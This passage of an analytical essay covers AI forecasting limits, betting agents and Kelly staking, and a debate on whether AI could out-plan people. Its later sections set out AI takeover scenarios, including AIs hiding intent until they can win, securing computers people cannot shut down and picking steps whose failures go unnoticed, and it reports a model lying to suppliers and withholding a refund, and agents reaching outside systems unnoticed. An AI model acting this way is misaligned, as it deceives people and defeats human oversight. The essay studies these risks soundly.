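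Alexander notes that the best people's Brier score for world events on Metaculus is 0.13 better than the score for answering 50% to everything, compared with 0.04 in sport. This shows that world events are easier to predict than football, but it doesn't show that the best people could still improve. Suppose half the questions have a 1% chance of a yes and the other half are fair coin tosses. A forecaster who knows each question's probability scores about 0.13, an improvement of 0.12 over always saying 50%, and nobody could do better.

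### Estimating a ceiling

Alexander then tried to estimate the limit. He used a scale based on Metaculus's scores. An average person scores about 0 on it, professional forecasters 35 and perfect foresight about 100. He put Samotsvety, a highly successful forecasting team, at 40 to 50. For each of three comparisons, he asked how much further AI might go, and what probability the resulting AI would give, on average, to an event that a market puts at 50% and that later happens.

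| If the best possible AI improves on people by as much as... | Its score | Average probability on events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| Markets improved on simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety improved on other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines improved on the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that the method is extremely rough. The second comparison takes Samotsvety's score as 50, 15 above the professionals, and adds another 15 to get 65. But that score relies on the team's own account of its record, and a reviewer suggested 40 would be more realistic. With 40, the same calculation would give 45, which is below the 50 he began with. The chess comparison triples the gap between the team and the professionals. Adding the tripled gap to the team's score gives 95 if that score is 50 and 55 if it is 40, so his figure of 85 depends on some generous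 rounding.

There is also no reason a three-pawn lead in chess should correspond to any particular lead in forecasting. Alexander says he guessed some of the reference points with rough arithmetic, increasingly relied on AI to do it, and used a scale that distorts distances. His range of 54% to 62% assumes that AI brings gains similar to those of past advances, and he accepts that the true figure could be completely different.

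The range does help show what a large improvement would look like. The best possible AI would move a 50% market only to 54%, but this is an average over the events that happen. Suppose a calibrated AI looks at 100 questions that the market puts at 50%, and gives 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Of the 50 events that happen, 32 will come from the first group and 18 from the second, so the AI's average probability for them is 54%. To average 62%, it would have to divide the questions into groups of about 75% and 25%.

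That would be valuable to anyone whose decision depends on whether the chance is above or below, say, 60%. The Brier score on these questions would improve from 0.25 to between 0.19 and 0.23.

### What would settle the dispute

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters. In July 2026 he expected the direction to become clear within a year and a decisive answer within two.

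The clearest test would be a repeated contest on the terms Hatch proposes. If successive AI systems beat fresh teams of the best forecasters by a growing margin on geopolitical questions, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong. The contest would need many more questions than the 99 in FutureEval's summer season, which couldn't have reliably detected a lead of less than about 6 points.

The organisers would also have to decide what help the people could use. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows them simple automated tools, and many forecasters already use AI for research. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. A team that can consult the AI it is competing against may never fall far behind it, so the team's results would be weak evidence about the limits of unaided human judgement.

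If AI systems instead stopped improving at about the human level, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view but not prove it. The systems learn from similar data and read much of the same news, so they could all miss something that a different method would find. A plateau would be stronger evidence of irreducible uncertainty if it lasted through several generations of better models and new sources of information.

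The limit probably also varies between questions. Alexander suggests that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could know almost everything about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because the answer depends mainly on how AI and economies work. That seems optimistic, since the answer also depends on laws nobody has written and elections decades away. But he doesn't claim that any forecaster could be right every time, and he gives quantum events as an example of what even the best possible forecaster couldn't predict. Both sides expect the best forecasts of world events to remain probabilities, but they disagree about how close to 0% or 100% those probabilities can justifiably get.

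## Betting agents: from a good forecast to a good decision

Forecasters in a prediction market bet money on their probabilities, whereas those in a tournament risk only points. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks the chance is 60% should be glad to buy one for 50 cents. Someone who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Traders also have to decide how much to stake, and a bad decision can lose them money even when their forecast is good.

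### Kelly's rule

Suppose a trader believes that an event has probability *p* and stakes a share *f* of their wealth on it at price *q*. Each dollar staked makes a profit of *o* = (1 − *q*)/*q* if the event happens, and is lost if it doesn't. A win therefore multiplies the trader's wealth by 1 + *fo*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets these factors multiply together, so the long-run growth rate depends on the average of their logarithms:

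*G*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *fo*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth is fastest where a slight increase in *f* adds as much to one as it takes from the other, which happens when *po*/(1 + *fo*) = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*o* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

John Kelly of Bell Labs published this result in 1956. According to *KellyBench* (2026), Ed Thorp applied the same reasoning to blackjack and then to securities, and Bill Benter used it in betting markets. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) traces the idea back to Bernoulli, whose work Laplace also used.

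Now suppose the price is always 0.50 and the true chance is always 0.60. The table shows what happens to agents with different beliefs if they all follow Kelly's rule.

| Belief | Stake | Long-run growth per bet | $1,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10% | +1.5% | $4,500 |
| 0.60 | 20% | +2.0% | $7,490 |
| 0.70 | 40% | −0.2% | $783 |
| 0.80 | 60% | −8.1% | $0.21 |
| 1.00 | 100% | Broke after one loss | $0 |

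The calibrated agent, which believes 0.60, loses 40% of its bets but still grows steadily. The agent that believes 0.80 backs the same side and wins the same bets, but one win and one loss together leave it with 64% of the money it had before them. Its average wealth rises by 12% a bet because a few extremely lucky runs would make it very rich, but in almost every other run it loses nearly all its money.

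In the last row, the agent treats its best guess as certain. An exact forecast would be far more valuable than any of these beliefs, because an agent that had one could bet everything on the correct side and double its money every time. But an agent can get rich without one if its probabilities are accurate and differ from the price.

Caution reduces growth much less than overconfidence does. The agent that believes 0.55 is wrong by five points and still gets three-quarters of the best possible growth. For this reason, many traders stake only a fixed fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, says most implementations do this. With a quarter of the Kelly stake, the agent that believes 0.80 would bet 15% and grow by 1.9% a bet, but the calibrated agent's growth would fall from 2.0% to 0.9%.

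### Good scores and losing bets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities given by 23 language models, counting variants of the same model separately, with the profits from betting on them. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, used 1,367 events from Kalshi, a US prediction market. About three-quarters were sporting events. Every model received the same news and current prices and gave a probability for each contract. The researchers then simulated a $1 bet on whichever side was better value according to the model's probability.

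| Forecaster | Brier score | Average amount returned per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | $0.982 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | $0.970 |

GPT-5's probabilities were about as accurate as the market's, but its bets lost almost 6 cents per dollar. No model broke even, though Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, and the margin of error on its return was wide enough to include a profit.

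Part of the loss probably came from trading costs, since the "yes" and "no" contracts together can cost more than $1. The betting rule also staked a full dollar on every contract, even when the model's probability was close to the market price and Kelly's rule would have staked very little.

The rankings by score and by profit differ because a fixed bet depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the price is again 0.50 and the true chance 0.60. A forecaster who says 0.45 has a lower, and so better, expected Brier score than one who says 0.90 (0.2625 against 0.33), but buys the wrong contract and loses 10 cents on average, while the other gains 10 cents. If both used Kelly's rule instead, both would lose money in the long run, with wealth shrinking by about 2.5% a bet for the forecaster who says 0.45 and about 25% for the one who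 says 0.90.

Calibration doesn't guarantee a profit either. In Prophet Arena, 18 of the 23 models had smaller calibration errors than the market price. Suppose an agent gives 60% to every event in a group, where half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 70% chance, and the market prices all of them correctly. If 60% of the events happen, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts imply a ten-point advantage in every contract when it has none. If it followed Kelly's rule, its wealth would shrink by about 2% a bet.

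A trader therefore needs probabilities that remain calibrated when they disagree with the price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) warns that using Kelly's rule means treating the whole disagreement as a real advantage, which can lead to stakes that are far too large. Real advantages are usually small. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that an agent might improve on a busy market's Brier score by 0.01 to 0.03. In the worked example, the calibrated agent's expected score is 0.24 and the market's is 0.25, so a lead of 0.01 can be worth 2% a bet before trading costs.

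### Six models with real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. They chose their own stakes, up to a fixed limit of 15% of their account in any one market.

All six models lost money, from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Models whose first bet on a market was more often correct tended to do better, while those that did more research did not. But a higher win rate didn't guarantee a smaller loss. A preliminary version of Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of the positions it held until the result and lost 20.0% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 30.9% and lost less.

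For each model, between 71% and 97% of these positions were bets on the weather, so the results are weak evidence about politics or business. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration, which makes it hard to tell how much of the loss came from bad probabilities and how much from bad stakes. Frequent trading was also expensive because the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, enough to cancel a small advantage. The developers have since released stronger models.

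### Fixed rules for stakes and risk

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, blame the gap between forecasts and profits on the step that turns a probability into a trade. They argue that researchers have either ignored this step, used a crude rule such as betting $1 on everything, or left it to instructions in the model's prompt. As they interpret the Kalshi experiment, the models often failed to follow advice about risk, and only the limits built into the software worked.

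Their system, Raven-Agent, uses a language model to estimate probabilities and ordinary code to decide what to do with them:

1. It calculates each contract's expected return per month, so that a small gain next week can rank above a larger one next year.
2. It discards contracts below a minimum return and keeps the best four.
3. It stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount on each, or less if few contracts are available.
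4. It rejects trades that would exceed its limits on a single trade, on contracts tied to the same event or on total exposure.
5. It closes a position that has lost too much, and stops opening new ones if the whole account has fallen too far from its peak.

One recorded decision shows why the limits matter. In March 2026, contracts that paid out if crude oil stayed below $100 until the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and Raven-Agent put the chance of that at 82%. The full Kelly stake was 72.5% of its money, but Raven-Agent proposed staking 18.1%. If the market was right, a trader who bet the full Kelly stake had about a 65% chance of losing nearly three-quarters of their money.

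The researchers replayed decisions from the system's trading on Polymarket, another prediction market, under five policies, using the same forecasts and prices each time.

| Policy | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every apparent advantage | 58 | −10.7% |
| Larger stakes on larger apparent advantages | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on advantages above five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's filters, $10 stakes | 42 | −4.7% |
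| Raven-Agent's filters and stakes | 42 | +15.9% |

The second policy did so badly because the model's most extreme disagreements with the market were often mistakes. The model's forecasts overall had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%, so it is surprising that any rule could profit from them.

But that profit is weak evidence. Betting more on larger apparent advantages lost a lot of money over all 58 trades and made a profit over the 42 left after filtering, so the result depends heavily on the 16 trades that the filters removed. The archive also came from the system's own deployment, and a fair test would use new markets. When Wang and colleagues added 90 earlier trades and staked $10 on every trade, the return was 5.9%, with a margin of error that included a loss.

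### Faithful trades on biased beliefs

Better trading rules can limit the damage from a biased forecast, but they can't correct it. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated stock markets in which every trader was a language model. The share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back all shares at a fixed price at the end. The share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and the traders had the information to work this out.

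In each round, the agents forecast future prices and then placed their orders. Their trades followed their forecasts much more closely than earlier research had found for human investors. Ouyang and Sui suggest that a model's written forecast strongly influences the trade it generates next. But the agents extrapolated from recent price changes when making their forecasts. After a 10% price rise, they raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about six percentage points, although the share was worth no more than before.

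Acting on such beliefs can inflate a bubble, because agents that expect a rise place more buy orders and push the price up. The size of the error varied between models. Prices stayed almost exactly at 14 in markets of DeepSeek V3 agents, but were typically off by about 10 in markets of GPT-4o Mini agents. Prompts designed to suppress the biases made bubbles smaller. The agents also tended to sell shares that had risen above their purchase price, whatever they forecast, so their beliefs didn't explain every trade.

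Agents in other settings may bet less consistently with their beliefs. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup. It says 68% of them would have ended with more money if they had matched their stakes to their own probabilities, and that 24% of bets went against the outcome the agent's reasoning most supported. Such bets aren't always mistakes. If a team has a 40% chance of winning, paying 25 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it wins is a good decision, even though the team will probably not win.

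### Claims of large profits

A company founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the forecasting company FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes both claims but gives no audited accounts.

The Kalshi claim is more plausible than it sounds, because the calibrated agent in the worked example would need about 544 bets to multiply its money that much, or between two and three a day. In practice, though, it would soon struggle to find anyone to bet against. With $1 million it would stake $200,000 at a time, and an order that large would move the price in many markets. The founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the gain because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest.

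We also hear mainly about the winners. Suppose 100 firms have no skill, and their yearly results relative to the market vary around zero with a standard deviation of 20%. About 11 of them will beat the market by 25% or more, and those 11 are the most likely to talk about their results at a conference. Luck alone is a poorer explanation for turning $35 into $2 million, because no series of fair bets offers more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of such a gain. But a few people could still succeed by luck if hundreds of thousands tried, so a reader needs to know how many did and whether the account is accurate.

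### Choosing, sizing and surviving

A trader can ignore almost every available question, unlike a tournament entrant, who has to answer the ones the organisers set. The six models in the Kalshi experiment also spent a month trading on Polymarket, where they could search for their own markets, and lost only 1.1% on average. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best result and made no trades. The other five traded far less than on Kalshi, so their smaller losses don't prove that they chose better markets.

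An agent's decision to disagree with the market matters most. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models bet on 104 matches, and all the profit came from bets that agreed with the market. Claude cited the market price in every forecast but bet against it 58% of the time, and was the only model to lose money overall. Grok's stakes closely tracked its confidence, while Gemini staked an average of $84 out of a possible $100, which made its balance swing more than the others'.

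An agent must also survive when several of its forecasts are wrong together. On Kalshi, the early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in a few hours, when several related positions fell in value. A 15% limit on each market gives little protection against this, because six related positions can put 90% of the account at risk on effectively one bet. Raven-Agent's limit on each event would help if the contracts concerned the same event, but the agent could still count the temperature in New York and the snowfall in Washington as separate events, although a single storm might determine both.

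## Could an AI out-plan people over years?

A trader can avoid questions that nobody can answer and survive mistakes by keeping stakes small. An AI system in conflict with people might be able to do the same, and several writers expect it to win. Others think that neither side could predict events far enough ahead for greater intelligence to make much difference.

### Why some writers expect people to lose

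Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for defeat in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think one prediction is easy: people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. Articles on the book's website, including *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, explain their reasoning, which has four main steps:

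1. Intelligence consists of prediction and steering. Steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular result, as the chess engine Stockfish does when it works towards checkmate.
2. AI will become much better than people at both. MIRI, the research institute that Soares heads, also expects it to have far greater speed and working memory.
3. As an AI becomes more capable, its predictions become more accurate, but it doesn't automatically steer towards results that people want.
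4. If its goals conflict with people's, the AI will get its way because it is better at steering.

This argument doesn't rely on exact forecasts. Yudkowsky and Soares treat predictions as probabilities and accept that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They also expect plans to change. For example, a scientist halfway through building an experiment may discover that it needs stronger magnets. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they point out that even Stockfish doesn't know everything that follows from the rules of chess.

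An observer can be confident that Kasparov will beat a weaker player because the gap in skill is large and skill decides chess games. Confidence that people would lose to an AI requires the same two conditions. Chess players start with equal forces and can't call for help, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with control of nearly all the world's factories, armies and power stations.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could win even if they were no more intelligent than people. He assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate with one another to do it. His scenario then goes roughly as follows:

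1. A company trains an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so the company can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.
2. The copies earn money, which pays for more computers, and make the software more efficient. Their numbers could reach billions.
3. Businesses and governments use them widely, perhaps even to operate robots and weapons.
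4. The AIs mostly behave well until they have a good chance of winning together.
5. They secure computers that people can't shut down, often with the help of human allies, and build up enough strength to overpower everyone else.

The first figure equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, or more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. It depends on old estimates of how much computing power each copy would need. If each copy needed 100 times more, the company could run only about as many copies as there are people in the US armed forces.

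Karnofsky's AIs have to judge whether they would probably win if they acted now and whether waiting would improve their chances, but they don't need to foresee events years ahead. They also have to predict one another, since an AI that rebelled too early could expose the rest. This could be difficult for AIs from different companies. In Diplomacy, even two versions of the same program from separate training runs worked together badly. It would probably be easier for copies of a single system.

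### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, but doubt that it will have a decisive advantage in long-term strategy. They also think most discussions make the wrong comparison, because by the time such an AI existed, people would have powerful AI tools of their own.

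They therefore imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The engineers do short-term work, meaning work that others can judge as soon as it is finished. A customer can test a piece of software, and an engineer can check a bridge design before anyone builds it. But nobody can be confident that a ten-year company strategy is good until the company has tried it.

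An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this should increase the firm's market share. The human chief executive could consider the explanation and later check the market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after examining thousands of possible replies. The firm would have to trust the AI and follow the strategy for years to benefit.

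Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work well in business. They expect business forecasts, like weather forecasts, to be no better than the base rate beyond some point in the future, however complex the model. Intelligence should therefore help most with problems that are neither easy nor impossible to predict. An AI might be a much better engineer than a human, but it would have a much smaller advantage, if any, as a chief executive.

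They describe their claims as more likely than not and acknowledge some contrary evidence. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess engines consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because engines had become too strong for people to contribute anything.

Even if nobody can forecast the market ten years ahead, a human chief executive may still be slower than an AI one, or may reject good advice. The limit on forecasting reduces the AI's advantage, but it is no reason to think that putting a person in charge helps. A person might help for another reason, such as knowing what customers and employees want.

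### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the average cognitive scores of Swedish men in different occupations. The scores come from tests the men took for the army. Dal Bó and colleagues had matched these scores with the men's later careers. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
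|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

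Leaders score lower than doctors, although they generally earn more. Barak and Edelman infer that the ability to process information matters less in jobs with longer horizons. If this ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scores. The army's scale can't identify that group, because about 4% of people receive the highest score. But an average of 6.7 shows that many heads of large companies scored well below the top.

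The differences between chief executives suggest the opposite. Barak and Edelman say a decision has a longer horizon if it involves more time or more people. By that definition, running a large company should have a longer horizon than running a small one, yet chief executives' scores rise with company size. The heads of the largest companies score almost the same as lawyers and judges.

A simpler explanation for the scores, noted by AI Impacts, is that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities in a chief executive, such as charisma. If success depended equally on ten unrelated qualities, including intelligence, and companies chose the best 1% of candidates overall, those chosen would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in each quality. That is almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. But in this example, extra intelligence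 would improve a leader's performance as much at the top of the scale as in the middle.

A better test would compare similar companies whose leaders had different scores. Even that test would cover only the range of human ability, so it couldn't show how much a company would gain from a leader who could read every internal document each morning.

### From unpredictable events to weak plans

Heninger and Johnson reach a similar conclusion from chaos, and *Limits of the Technological Singularity* makes much the same case in more detail. Together with Barak and Edelman's point about AI tools, their argument has this structure:

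1. Many important events are impossible to predict beyond some horizon, however intelligent the forecaster is.
2. Long-term success depends on predicting those events.
3. Beyond a certain level, more intelligence therefore adds little to long-term success.
4. People with AI tools can reach that level.
5. An AI therefore couldn't reliably out-plan them over years.

The first premise holds for pinball and the weather. In a simple chaotic equation from *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), measuring the starting number a million times more accurately extends the forecast only from 49 steps to 74.

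People may be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. AI Impacts estimates that wherever the brain is chaotic, a perfect copy's activity would stop matching the original's in less than a second. In that case, an AI couldn't choose its words by testing them on an exact simulation of the listener. But nobody has established how much this chaos affects behaviour, and people are often predictable in ways that matter. For example, a shopkeeper who halves the price of bread can expect to sell more of it without simulating any customers.

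The weak point in the argument is the claim that long-term success depends on predicting unpredictable events. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* bases this claim on the idea that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it. Heninger made the same assumption in his pinball essay.

People have completed many long projects without predicting everything that might affect them, so an AI wouldn't need to either. In 1961, nobody could have forecast who would be US president in 1969 or what the weather would be on launch day. NASA still put people on the Moon in 1969, because its engineers could predict how rockets would behave, test the parts and postpone a launch in bad weather.

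AI Impacts accepts the limits on prediction but gives other reasons to doubt the conclusion. People are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic systems. Even finding good rules of thumb for such a system is difficult. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the AI's advantage may be smaller than expected, but not that it would be close to zero.

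### Planning without a long-range forecast

An AI could start by choosing plans that work in many possible futures. Suppose one plan earns 100 if the price of oil rises and nothing if it falls, while another earns 60 either way. If each outcome is equally likely, the second plan is better, because the first earns only 50 on average. An exact forecast would raise the average to 80 by letting the planner pick the better plan each time, but the planner can do reasonably well without one. Finding the second plan may take a lot of intelligence, but carrying it out requires no forecast of the oil price.

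An AI could also use feedback, as pinball players do when they catch the ball. Feedback is less reliable against people who are also watching, because they can undo the AI's progress. For example, a person can defeat a thermostat by repeatedly opening a window, even if they can't predict exactly when the heater will come on.

The side that reacts more quickly then has an advantage. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another article by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a hypothetical AI that does research thousands of times faster than the best human scientists. Some work can't go that fast, because experiments take time. For example, a crop trial that takes a summer would take an AI a summer too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that even a superintelligent AI designing a fusion power plant would need to run experiments and improve its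 design in stages.

People with AI tools could also work faster, but a firm whose human chief executive approves every major decision will have to wait for that person. Suppose a small error in a company's estimate of demand doubles every day. If the firm corrects it daily, the error never exceeds twice its original size, but if the firm corrects it weekly, the error grows to 128 times its original size. Slow decisions do more harm when the future is harder to predict, so Barak and Edelman's point about unpredictability could count against the firm with a human in charge.

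Another option is to make the surroundings more predictable. The grower could build a greenhouse to keep out frost. A company can sign a fixed-price contract for fuel, and an AI could give tasks to copies of itself, whose behaviour it knows well. People can do the same. For example, Barak and Edelman suggest using AI tools to build computer systems with mathematical proofs that certain kinds of attack can't succeed. Such systems would protect against both human criminals and AI without anyone having to forecast the next attack.

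### Small advantages and unequal starts

Even a slight advantage can matter if an agent uses it many times. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* tested Stockfish on 100 chess positions and found that extra calculation seemed to stop helping. The engine was as likely to pick a top move after examining about 8 million positions as after about a billion. But the paper estimates that a player who makes a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60% to 70% of games.

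Small advantages build up in business too, because a company can reinvest its profits. If the AI-led firm starts at half the size of its rival but grows 3% faster each year, it will catch up after about 23 years. If it grows 10% faster, it will catch up in just over seven. Meanwhile, the rival can copy the AI-led firm's products, hire better staff or buy the firm. A large enough head start can therefore protect the weaker planner, as an extra rook can protect a weaker chess player, but only if the stronger side doesn't have time to close the gap.

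These calculations assume that the advantages accumulate. If each success leads the rival to respond more strongly, the AI-led firm might never catch up. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs avoid this problem because their owners profit from running more of them and so help them grow. People's greater starting resources then give little protection, because people voluntarily hand over many of those resources.

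Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and compare persuasion to convincing a child to give up a toy. But a parent who can't persuade the child can still wait until bedtime to take the toy away. An AI also wouldn't need to persuade any particular person. If each of 100 people had an independent 5% chance of agreeing to help, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would agree.

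But the refusals could expose the AI. On average, 19 people would refuse before the first one agreed. If each refusal had a 5% chance of leading to a report to the authorities, the AI would have only about a 51% chance of finding a helper before the first report, even with an unlimited number of people to ask. The same problem affects any plan that has to stay secret.

### Ten steps and an alert opponent

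Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. If one failure ends the plan, it has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of success. A plan with 100 such steps would succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, which is why the boxed AI's long chain of events is so implausible.

Now suppose the planner can retry each failed step once, and the failure has changed nothing else. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The improvement comes from finding out what went wrong in time to try again, since the planner's forecasts are no better than before.

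If an opponent notices every failure and prevents the retry, the figure returns to 35%. The table shows the figure when the opponent notices only some failures.

| Chance that the opponent notices a failure and prevents the retry | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 100% | 35% |

A more capable planner would fail less often. If each step of a ten-step plan succeeded 95% of the time and an opponent prevented every retry, the plan would work about 60% of the time. Halving the failure rate would help about as much as facing an opponent who noticed only half of the planner's failures, so the planner could retry the rest.

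The planner can also choose steps whose failures look harmless, or wait until it no longer matters whether anyone notices. People have to recognise what a failure means and act before the next attempt. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but points out that civil wars can begin quickly once rebels see a chance of winning. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the systems of outside organisations, and that the companies had not always noticed at the time.

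People also need to be able to try again after a failure. A government that fails to stop one computer attack can repair the damage and improve its defences, but it couldn't recover from losing control of its armed forces. An AI that can survive its failures may win against people who can't, even if it is only slightly better at each step.

### Learning to plan over years

The same arithmetic makes long-term planning hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a reward. Barak and Edelman point out that if the reward comes only after the last step, and every step might lead to a dead end, the chance of getting any useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 10% risk per step, 35% of attempts would reach a reward ten steps away, but hardly any would reach one 100 steps away.

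A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try something else, which a chief executive can't do with last year's decisions. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful AI mainly on short-term tasks. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. AI companies have since made it a standard part of training language models, including for tasks that take many steps.

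Developers can reduce the difficulty by rewarding progress along the way. They can also train the AI in simulated businesses, which they can restart as often as they like. The AI might still do badly in a real business if the simulated customers and competitors were too simple.

### AI agents running shops

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated business to see whether language models could work steadily towards a goal over months (Backlund and Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, 2025). Each model started with $500 and a vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day, none of which is difficult on its own.

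Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 in final net worth over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with less money than it started with. Some agents acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and their responses became confused when they couldn't stock the machine. The failures weren't clearly linked to when a model's working memory filled up. The agents mainly failed to detect and correct ordinary mistakes, and no forecast of the next six months would have fixed that.

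Later models did much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and again starts with $500, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Opus 4.6 made a steady profit, but far less than the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

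Opus 4.6 made some of its profit dishonestly. Andon Labs reported that it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund it never paid. In a real business, such behaviour could lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so the simulated results may overstate how well the same strategy would work over several years among people who remember how the shop treated them.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude could set prices, talk to customers and order stock, while people handled the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing Claude's limits, so they were harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers.

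In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which the shop largely stopped having weeks where it lost money. One of the most useful changes was requiring the AI to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Like Raven-Agent's fixed betting rules, this prevented predictable mistakes without improving the model's forecasts.

The second phase also had an AI chief executive, which was supposed to keep the shopkeeper under control. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic thought the shop had probably improved despite its chief executive. This fits Barak and Edelman's doubts about AI chief executives, but the shopkeeper and chief executive used the same model, so they may have had the same weaknesses. A more direct test of Barak and Edelman's claim would have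 two shops compete for the same customers for several years, one run entirely by AI and the other by a person with equally good AI staff.
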